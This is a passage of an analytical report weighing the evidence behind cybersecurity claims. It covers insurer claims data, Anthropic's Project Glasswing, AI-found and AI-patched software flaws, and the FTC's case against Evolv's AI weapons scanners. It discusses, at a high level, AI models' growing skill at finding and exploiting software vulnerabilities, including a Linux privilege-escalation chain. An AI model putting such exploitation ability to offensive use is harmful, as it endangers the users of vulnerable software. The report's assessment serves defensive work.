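An insurer can use either kind of difference because it only needs to predict which clients will make claims, but a buyer needs to know whether switching products would prevent any. A discount for a named product is good evidence that its users have had fewer or cheaper claims, and weaker evidence that the product is the reason. Sophos users paid 36 per cent more than Mimecast users, although their claim rate was only 9 per cent higher, and three years later Sophos topped the ranking.

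### Looking for AI in the claims

None of the claims reports that At-Bay, Marsh, Coalition or Chubb published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of an AI-based product. The only AI variable in Woods and Seymour's review came from IBM's report and concerned the cost of a breach, not its likelihood.

One question in Marsh's 2023 questionnaire asked whether a firm's security operations centre ran around the clock, responded to incidents, used threat intelligence, improved its processes and combined signatures with "heuristic-based detection", which looks for suspicious features and need not involve AI. The question's signal strength was 1.56, below the 2.19 for having a basic centre, and the result doesn't separate the detection method from the other four features. Marsh's 2025 study found that each additional quarter of a firm's computers covered by endpoint detection and response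 (EDR) products was associated with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of a breach, but it measured how widely firms used the products, not how the products worked. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that automated patching also did well, but a simple script can install patches without AI.

The *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) from Chubb, a large insurer, attributes a stable number of incidents in some countries partly to "AI-driven detection systems", citing "recent reports". The next sentence gives average breach costs that match IBM's 2025 figures, so Chubb may be repeating other companies' explanations instead of drawing on its own claims data.

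Other insurers' results for 2025 differ. Coalition's average claim fell 19 per cent to $116,000, which Coalition credited to stronger security and faster response, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). At-Bay's average claim rose to a record $221,000. The two companies insure different firms, so both figures can be right, but neither measures how well any product works.

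At-Bay recommends AI for email, and says in *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* that AI-powered products catch fraud that traditional tools miss, naming its own service as an example. It gives no claim rates for firms that use such products, but reports that its service has blocked an active threat for every customer, which is a proxy measure.

At-Bay could measure the effect on fraud claims directly. It already gives eligible policyholders another email product, Fraud Defense, at no extra cost, and could switch it on for them in random order. About 2 in 100 of its clients make a financial fraud claim each year. Detecting a one-fifth reduction in those claims would take roughly 17,000 firms with the product and 17,000 without it for a year, and At-Bay insures close to 40,000.

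A criminal group called Akira caused more than 40 per cent of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and 60 per cent of the victims had a leading EDR product. Whether that is a bad result depends on how many of At-Bay's clients own one. If 60 per cent do, owners were as likely as other clients to become victims, but if 90 per cent do, owners were only one-sixth as likely.

At-Bay also reports that every victim that avoided full encryption had a managed service with round-the-clock monitoring. It does not say how many of the victims that suffered full encryption had one. At-Bay sells such a service, describes it as "AI-powered" and advertises a 99.999 per cent "incident avoidance rate" without explaining the calculation. That rate means one failure in 100,000, which can hardly refer to customers, since At-Bay insures fewer than half that many firms. It may refer to alerts, most of which are harmless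 anyway.

At-Bay credits the ransomware result to "actual human experts watching the network". Two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or at weekends, when a firm without such a service may have nobody looking at its alerts.

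## Project Glasswing and AI that finds software flaws

A firm can install a patch only after somebody has found the flaw and somebody has written the fix. AI models now do much of the work of finding vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. A fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they own a security product.

As recently as July 2024, the US agency CISA reported modest results from a pilot of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities in government systems. It concluded that the AI tools worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn the AI tools, and the gain could be negligible.

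### The announcement of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and a programme for using it, Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

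Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. In June it began adding about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

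The argument for the programme was that models this capable would soon reach people who would misuse them, and that defenders who got access first could fix the worst flaws in time. Anthropic hoped this would help give defenders "a durable advantage", but it gave no date for the advantage and no way to measure it. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since participants pay for the model once they use up their credits and warnings about how dangerously capable it is also promote it.

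### Exploiting flaws and finding them

Two months later, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. Its paper *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program may write data outside the memory set aside for it. An attacker must also exploit the flaw, by working out an input that uses this mistake to take control of the computer.

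To track how well models exploit software flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Evidence that Anthropic did not control therefore supports the claim of a jump in this ability.

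The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. But these organisations had just begun spending far more on looking for them. An earlier model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws, and the start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The browser maker Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

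When Epoch AI wrote, no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find flaws in source code. Anthropic often cites CyberGym, on which the best models' scores rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent this year. But in CyberGym, the model gets a description of a known flaw and must write code that triggers it, which is closer to exploiting a flaw than to finding one. In a fair test, Mythos Preview and an older model would get the same budget and the same unexamined code, and reviewers who don't know which model wrote each report would check the results.

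Skill at exploiting flaws helps defenders in one respect, because a model that can build a working attack can prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical gain in this work is a lower rate of false alarms.

### Found and confirmed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The people who look after an open-source program, many of them volunteers, are called its maintainers. The table tracks the flaws from discovery until they no longer threaten anyone.

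| Stage | Anthropic's count on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found | 37,966 candidates |
| Confirmed | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms had checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | No count |
| No longer exploitable anywhere | No count |

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produced, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms check candidates by reproducing the problem. They found 94.2 per cent of those they reviewed to be real, but they have reviewed only 17 per cent of the candidates and work on the most serious-looking ones first. The rate for the rest could be higher or lower.

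The rate also relies on a generous definition of "real". According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach that part of the code. Anthropic calls the rate one proxy for impact and the number of patches a more reliable one.

The model also overstates how serious its findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

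The worst recorded experience comes from curl, a data transfer tool used by countless programs. In May its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from Mythos Preview, one of which proved to be a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found better flaws than earlier tools had. By November curl had received 45 more reports from Anthropic and assessed 25 of them, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low severity. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) notes that Stenberg has also credited Anthropic with finding a significant vulnerability, which curl fixed in October.

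A rejection rate of 76 per cent and a confirmation rate of 94 per cent are compatible. The outside firms may not have screened curl's reports, and curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world. Axelsson's arithmetic on rare events applies to code as well as networks, so the same model can seem excellent to one program's maintainer and useless to another's. Suppose a model examines 10,000 suspicious places in a program, recognises 90 per cent of the real flaws and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless places. In a neglected program with 500 real flaws, it reports 450 real ones and 190 false ones, so 70 per cent of its reports are right. In a well-audited program with only 50, it reports 45 real ones and 199 false ones, so 18 per cent are right.

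*AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Deception Benchmark, which AWS built to test for this weakness. It has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages. The safe samples contain a real vulnerability pattern and a protection that stops attackers from exploiting it, such as a network rule. A model must classify each sample as vulnerable or safe in one pass, without hints. AWS tested 12 models from five providers and found many false positives.

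The benchmark shows that models often miss the protection around risky code. It doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because AWS removed the samples that models classified easily and made others harder until the models struggled. Commercial tools also take many steps and can run the code to check a suspected flaw. AWS is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Claude, so it had little obvious reason to make the models look bad.

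### Reported and fixed

By November, only 1,862 of the flaws that outside firms confirmed had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says that many real ones are waiting because it lacks the staff to report them. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without the outside check, in many cases because maintainers had asked for everything at once and so took on the checking themselves.

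The best-known criticism of the programme is that few of the flaws it finds get fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger, which lists each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Of its 7,349 entries on 2 November, only 217 were marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers with no fix recorded. The rest were duplicates, withdrawn entries and flaws awaiting a report. VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes than in September, while the number of candidates had grown by almost 12,000.

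Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic to comment and had received no answer by 11 November. Anthropic does not seem to have replied in public since. Its dashboard, however, lists 629 fixes. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this figure includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. The 217 are a subset of the 629. The dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, so maintainers released about 208 more in two months. The 15 in VulnCheck's comparison mostly reflects how the ledger records fixes. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches, which probably explains part of the difference.

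VulnCheck also seems to have misread the jump in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600 since September. It took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. By that definition, its totals had counted many flaws more than once, and maintainers had received repeated reports of the same bug. Better evidence for the worry about delay came in September, when Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

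By Anthropic's own count, maintainers have fixed 12 per cent of the flaws it reported. In May, when the share was 6 per cent, Anthropic offered three explanations in the first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). It said that most reports were still within the customary 90 days for preparing a fix, that some maintainers patch without announcing it, and that many were overloaded, with some asking Anthropic to slow down.

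Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) records that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November those reports were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that first batch, they would cover 39 per cent of it. Unless many of the May reports were duplicates or maintainers fixed hundreds of flaws unnoticed, most of the batch was still unpatched well after the 90 days. The overload therefore looks like the main cause. Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out bugs not yet patched.

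Developers who fix their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Anthropic's partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May. The ledger leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so VulnCheck's count covers only the part of Glasswing where repairs depend on volunteers.

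Checking reports before sending them may also help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search that sends maintainers a reproducible proof with each report, and they have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings. The 15 projects it covers may be unusually responsive, but the gap between 80 and 12 per cent is large.

### Patches written by AI

If maintainers are the bottleneck, AI could perhaps write the fixes as well. Off-By-1-Labs, a new research unit at the password manager company 1Password, tested this. Tarre (2026) reports in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* that the researchers chose six complex, recently published flaws in widely used software, including Linux and Chrome. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each write 540 patches for every flaw, varying the instructions and the setup. They then removed 400 attempts in which the model had tried to look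 up an existing patch.

| Result | Share of 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Fixed the flaw with no significant side effects | 26.0% |

More than a third of the working patches were fragile, typically because they blocked one malicious input but left the underlying flaw, which an attacker could reach another way. Such a patch is arguably worse than an obvious failure, because it passes a quick test and the maintainer closes the report.

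The study is less precise than its 6,080 attempts suggest, because they all targeted the same six flaws. They provide much less evidence about other flaws than about those six, and a different six could have produced a very different average. The researchers deliberately picked hard cases, and routine bugs are presumably easier. Anthropic has since released newer models. In May it reported that business customers had used an earlier one to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, but it did not say how many of those patches proved effective.

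Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, including an automated check. At a success rate of 26 per cent, a good patch would cost only roughly $10 in computing. It is harder to identify which one in four is good. Anthropic told the researchers that patch writing had advanced faster than patch checking, and that checks should run the code instead of just reading it. Until such checks are reliable, a maintainer with 40 unread bug reports who receives an AI patch for each will also have 40 patches to review.

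### Installed by users

A maintainer's fix protects nobody until people install it, as Anthropic acknowledges on its dashboard. Many people install fixes late or never. Open-source code is also built into other products, so a fix may have to pass through several companies before it reaches users. One flaw on Anthropic's list was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. It would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser uses to check that a bank's website is genuine. A patch exists, but it still has to be installed on the devices.

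The credit-rating company Moody's found that even flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to an Infosecurity Magazine headline from October 2026. But hurrying is risky, because a patch can break a working system. In November 2026 the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, the Associated Press reported. Several other large organisations suffered outages that week, but the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked.

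### Which flaws attackers use

Attackers ignore most vulnerabilities. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly recorded flaws to Anthropic's work, about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 recorded in 2026 by 9 November. It knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 and concluded that the danger had been oversold.

A low number of exploited flaws could mean success, with developers fixing the flaws before attackers found out about them. It could also mean that nobody was ever likely to use them. The comparison with other flaws is not decisive either. According to the French technology site Clubic, the total number of flaws for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, and the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. At that rate, attackers would exploit about six of Anthropic's 442 flaws. Two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in twenty,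 and attackers have had little time to use the newest ones.

Even with the exploited share steady at 1.4 per cent, the number of exploited flaws doubles if the number of recorded flaws doubles. If AI had mostly been finding obscure bugs that no attacker would bother with, the share should have fallen.

Finding and fixing software flaws can prevent only some breaches. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches found that 31 per cent began with an exploited flaw. The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password or a deceived employee. Even perfect software would not remove the starting point of roughly two-thirds of today's breaches, and some attackers who lost their usual way in would switch to another.

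Finding new flaws can prevent only part of the 31 per cent, since attackers often use flaws that already have a fix. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those breaches used a flaw nobody but the attacker knew about. Suppose too that AI would have found 60 per cent of these flaws first, that maintainers would have fixed 80 per cent of what it found, and that 70 per cent of users would have installed the fix in time. Out of 100 breaches, the number prevented would be

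31 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 5.

If maintainers fixed only 12 per cent of what was reported, as they have so far with Anthropic's open-source reports, the number prevented would be less than one. It would rise only to about 1.3 if AI found every one of these flaws, and to about 1.6 if maintainers instead fixed a quarter of what was reported.

The 31 per cent leaves out the benefit of fixing flaws that intruders use after they get in. Intruders who log in with a stolen password often need a flaw to move from an ordinary account to full control of the machine. Mythos Preview found a chain of flaws in Linux that allowed this, and maintainers have patched it. Such fixes don't stop a breach from starting but can make it less harmful, which raises *S* instead of *s* in Grigg's formula.

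### The case for a delayed benefit

Much of the evidence above comes from the first seven months of a programme whose promoters expected the work to take years. Open-source patches grew from 97 to 629 in under six months, and the share of reports with a patch doubled even though Anthropic reported three times as many flaws. Fixes in partners' own products came faster and aren't counted in those totals. A repaired flaw normally stays repaired, and one that survived 27 years of human review might have survived another ten, until an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview found it. The repairs would then prevent attacks some time after such models become common.

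This argument is good, and probably right about the flaws that people have fixed. It also gives defenders a reason to hurry, since attackers with similar models will not need to wait for maintainers. But "the benefit is coming" can become the sort of claim Herley warned about, which no disappointing data can refute. To avoid that, Anthropic would have to say what results it expects and by when.

Anthropic could easily publish some of the data. For the flaws reported each month, it could give the share that maintainers had fixed after 90 and 180 days, using the maintainers' severity ratings. If the benefit is only delayed, that share should rise in later batches. Installation of the fixes can also be measured for programs that face the internet. Anthropic's list includes flaws in Exim, which runs mail servers, and nginx, which runs websites, and insurers already scan their clients for outdated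 software of this kind.

Another sign would be that a program's flaws are running out. A second scan with the same model and budget should then find far fewer new ones, and so should outside researchers. If each new model finds another few hundred, as happened with Firefox, defenders may only be keeping pace with what the next attacker can find.

Showing that scanning leads attackers to exploit fewer flaws would take an experiment. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers sign up, and the company could scan new applicants in random order. If attackers exploit a previously unknown flaw in one project in 50 in an ordinary year, and scanning halves that rate, detecting the difference would take about 2,300 projects scanned early and as many scanned a year later. Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects by November, so the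 trial would need several times as many projects as it had reached by then, or several years.

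## Evolv and the legal duty to have evidence for a claim

Rivals, journalists and customers do most of the checking of security vendors' claims, but in the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also check them under a law against deceptive business practices. In 2024 it used that law against Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company whose AI-based scanners screen people entering schools and stadiums for guns and knives. The case concerns physical security, but it is relevant to cybersecurity because the FTC compared an AI security claim with the evidence behind it. The FTC does not seem to have done this for any AI product that detects computer intrusions.

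### Evidence before the advertisement

American advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. An objective claim is one that facts can support or contradict, such as "stops 99 per cent of malware". The rule dates from a case against the drug company Pfizer in the early 1970s. According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review article, the FTC warned then that a claim made without prior evidence breaks the law even if it turns out to be true.

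The FTC (1984) set out the rule in a policy statement. Advertisers who say a product does something also imply that they have grounds for the claim, and people would rely on it less if they knew there were none. Evidence gathered later doesn't undo the violation, although the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to sue.

How much evidence an advertiser needs depends partly on the ad's wording. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. If an ad mentions no particular support, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts think is reasonable.

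These factors conflict for security products. A false claim can leave a hospital open to attack, which is a reason to demand strong evidence. But a trial that could show fewer breaches might need thousands of organisations, and its cost is a reason to accept weaker evidence. A vendor that advertises only a detection rate could probably satisfy the rule with a good laboratory test, while one that promises 30 per cent fewer breaches would need evidence about breaches.

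FTC orders against particular companies often require "competent and reliable" evidence. The Evolv order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), defines this as tests, studies or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient in light of everything else known on the question, so a vendor whose product failed four tests and passed one could not rely on the passing result alone.

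The rule puts the burden of proof on the vendor. Herley pointed out that critics cannot refute certain security claims, but under this rule they don't have to. A vendor that makes a claim without evidence breaks the law even if nobody can show that the claim is false.

### What Evolv promised schools

Evolv's scanner, Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects as people walk through. Software then classifies each object as a weapon or not. Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that Evolv said Express could screen up to 3,600 people an hour, nearly ten times as many as a metal detector. By late 2024, more than 800 schools had the scanners.

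The table lists Evolv's other main claims beside the allegations, as summarised in the FTC's announcement and Ferguson's (2024) *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

| Evolv's claim | The FTC's allegation |
|---|---|
| Express detects all weapons | It did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings |
| It ignores harmless personal items | Laptops, binders and water bottles set it off, and at higher settings the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent |
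| It cuts labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors | Evolv told schools that a more sensitive setting might require extra staff, and suggested conveyor belts |
| A "fully independent third party" had validated it | Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings |

In October 2022 a student at a high school in Utica, New York, stabbed another with a seven-inch knife that Evolv's Express scanners had reportedly missed. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the victim later sued Evolv for misrepresenting its technology. After the attack, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. If half of a school's 1,000 pupils set off an alarm, guards must check 500 bags every morning.

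Evolv's claims about detection and false alarms might each have been roughly true at some setting. But a more sensitive scanner finds more weapons and also flags more laptops, and a school can only use one setting at a time. The order therefore separately restricts claims that the product detects weapons, that it ignores harmless items, and that it does both together. A buyer of intrusion detection software should likewise ask whether the advertised detection rate and false positive rate come from the same configuration.

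The validation came from a sports security centre at the University of Southern Mississippi, which tested Express at a stadium in 2021. NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that the public version of the results had 25 pages, while a withheld version had 52 and put the detection rate for knives at 58 per cent. IPVM, the research firm that obtained the longer version, puts that rate at 53 per cent overall and zero for some knives in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*. Evolv allegedly helped edit the report of this test, whereas some software vendors used licence clauses to stop customers from publishing tests.

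Evolv had also said that Britain's National Protective Security Authority had tested its scanners. The authority does not carry out such tests, according to Dataconomy (2024).

### Twelve knives in the subway

New York City tried Express in its subway for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Police made 2,749 scans at 20 stations and found 12 knives and no guns. They published these results about two months after the pilot ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024). ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reported 118 false alarms, or 4.29 per cent of scans. If every knife set off an alarm, about one alarm in eleven was for a knife.

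The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". The pilot did not show that scanners keep guns off the subway, but it is weak evidence of how well Express detects them. If one rider in 5,000 carries a gun, even a perfect scanner would have a better than even chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. Riders could also refuse the search, and people carrying guns had good reason to. Nobody knows how many knives got through. Sending officers through with hidden weapons would have been a better test, and a school district in Madera, California, told Cera and Koppelman that it had done this.

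The pilot also did not test Evolv's claims about speed and staffing. At 3,600 people an hour, one scanner could have handled the month's scans in 46 minutes. Police did not say how long each scan took or how many officers the scanners needed.

Cera and Koppelman report that over seven months in schools in Dorchester County, Maryland, Express raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. The scanner flagged 23 per cent of scans, and one alert in 272 was real. Axelsson's arithmetic on rare attacks applies to schools too, because few pupils carry weapons and nearly all carry something made of metal.

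### The settlement and Evolv's answer

The five commissioners voted unanimously to bring the case, and a federal magistrate judge signed the agreed order on 5 December 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true.

The order bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, testing or its use of AI unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The EFF, a digital rights group, wrongly described these claims as blocked outright and asked what the company had left to sell.

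Evolv also had to let some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them within 60 days. Schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days had no such right, presumably because they had already seen what the scanners could do. Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers kept their contracts.

Evolv (2024) said it disagreed with the allegations, that the inquiry concerned "past marketing language", and that the FTC had not challenged the core efficacy of its products. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. However, the FTC did not allege that the scanners were useless, and it did not stop Evolv from selling them.

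Many customers were satisfied. Schools told Cera and Koppelman that the scanners had found guns, and in Prince William County, Virginia, the number of weapons other than guns fell by 72 per cent in a year. A fund affiliated with the publisher of Cera and Koppelman's article owned Evolv shares. The customers' satisfaction seems genuine, but it is weak evidence about detection because they see the weapons that a scanner finds but seldom the ones it misses. A fall in weapons found could mean that pupils stopped bringing them or that the scanners missed them.

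The order still appears to be in force, as the FTC's case page listed no change to it in September 2026. Evolv has continued to grow, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

### Other orders over AI claims

A week after announcing the Evolv settlement, the FTC acted against IntelliVision, a Californian company that sells facial recognition software. IntelliVision had advertised one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". It also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, when the real number was about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. The order requires "competent and reliable testing" before the company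 claims a lack of bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). The FTC finalized the 20-year order in January 2025, and its case page showed no withdrawal in January 2026.

IntelliVision's claims were easier to check than most security claims because NIST, the US standards agency, tests facial recognition programs, and its results undercut what the company had said. No public body measures how many breaches a security product prevents, so a regulator checking that kind of claim would have to start from the vendor's own evidence.

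The FTC can also set aside its own orders. Inside Privacy reports that on 22 December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools, after concluding that the alleged facts did not violate the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. The White House had told the FTC in July 2025 to review all its orders for such burdens. The Rytr case concerned a tool that could write fake reviews, not an unsupported claim about performance. Ferguson, who chaired the commission when it dropped the Rytr order, had fully supported the Evolv order, so that order looks less likely to be set aside.

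No FTC action of 2025 or 2026 seems to have challenged the advertised performance of an AI cybersecurity product. The agency's recent data security cases concern companies that protected data badly. In June 2026, for example, it issued an order against the school software company Illuminate over a breach more than four years earlier that exposed the personal data of 10.1 million students, according to GovTech's *FTC Orders Illuminate to Improve Security, Limit Data Retention* (2026).

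### What the law does not reach

Advertisers are free to exaggerate in ways that nobody takes literally. Lawyers call this puffery, and the FTC (1983) said in its policy on deception that it generally would not pursue such claims. "The world's most trusted security platform" is probably puffery.

Vague claims are a bigger gap. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, recorded that Evolv said Express created "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" two months later, and "safer zones" by November 2023. One missed knife refutes "weapons-free", but it is hard to say what would refute "safer", since any scanner that ever finds a weapon arguably makes a place safer. "Reduces cyber risk" is just as hard to refute. The FTC can act on what an advertisement implies as well as what it states, but it would first have to show that buyers read "reduces risk" as promising a reduction of a particular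 size. The rule may therefore lead careful vendors to make less informative claims.

Organisations get some protection, as the school districts did. But the FTC judges an advertisement by how a reasonable member of the ad's intended audience would understand it, and the agency may expect a security chief to be more sceptical than a shopper. Many American state consumer laws cover only purchases for personal or household use. The licence terms that Grigg pointed to further weaken business buyers' position.

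Enforcement came late for Evolv's customers. IPVM published the withheld test results in the autumn of 2022, Evolv disclosed the FTC's inquiry in October 2023, and the settlement followed 13 months later. Such investigations are usually confidential until they end, so schools might have had no warning if Evolv had not disclosed this one.

The FTC did not fine Evolv or win refunds for schools' past service. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the legal route the FTC used allows only orders about future conduct. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, thought that even the right to cancel went beyond the agency's powers. Evolv's investors sued over its claims about Express and its accounts. Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* records a $15 million settlement, for which they sought a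 court's preliminary approval in April 2026.

Security vendors know which of their rivals' claims to doubt, and they can complain to the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body. The division can only recommend changes, as BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s* explains.

People harmed by a product can also sue, but they have to show that the product was to blame. In November 2026 four teenagers sued Omnilert, whose software looks for guns in school camera footage, along with Baltimore County, school officials and police officers. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports their allegation that officers held them at gunpoint after the software mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Somebody had already cancelled the alert, so a court may have to divide the blame between the software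 and the people who handled the alert. A company that suffers a breach would face a similar problem if it sued a vendor whose product had raised an alert that nobody read.

Britain has a close equivalent of the American rule. The advertising industry's code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, including in advertisements to businesses. The Advertising Standards Authority enforces the code and can have an advertisement withdrawn, but it cannot impose fines. European Union law lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. Separate directives cover advertising to consumers and to businesses.

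## Proposed measures of whether security is improving

Governments spend money and write rules to make whole economies more secure, but they have little evidence of whether this works. In February 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, complained that the White House's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy had no measures of outcomes. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, replied that such measures "do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general".

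The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, largely agrees with the office in *Counting the costs*, which describes two problems. Nobody knows how much harm cyber incidents cause, so nobody can tell whether security is getting better or worse. Nobody measures how much harm a particular policy or practice prevents, either.

Estimates of the total harm from cyber incidents differ enormously. For 2022 the International Monetary Fund put reported losses worldwide at about $5 billion, while the FBI counted $10.3 billion in the United States alone. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser at the White House, quoted a worldwide cost of $8.4 trillion that year, about 1,700 times the IMF's figure. The organisations that publish such totals disagree about what counts as a cyber incident, and few explain their methods.

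Advice on passwords shows why the second problem matters. NIST used to recommend complex characters and frequent changes, so that attackers would have to try every combination and start again after each change. The reasoning was sound, but it ignored how users would react. They rotated between similar passwords and added endings such as "123!", which attackers soon learned to guess.

Good evidence on other practices is also scarce. Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research looked for systematic studies on which to base a security standard for local governments. According to its *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, it rejected many sources that did not document their methods, and only three qualified, including one from a vendor, Microsoft.

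### The case for counting harm

The Atlantic Council divides possible measures into inputs, such as laws and market incentives; attributes of the digital world, such as the number of known flaws or the share of firms using a product; and outcomes. Most published figures describe attributes, which are proxy measures. GAO suggested counting incident reports and government operations against criminal groups, but the Atlantic Council objects that neither is an outcome.

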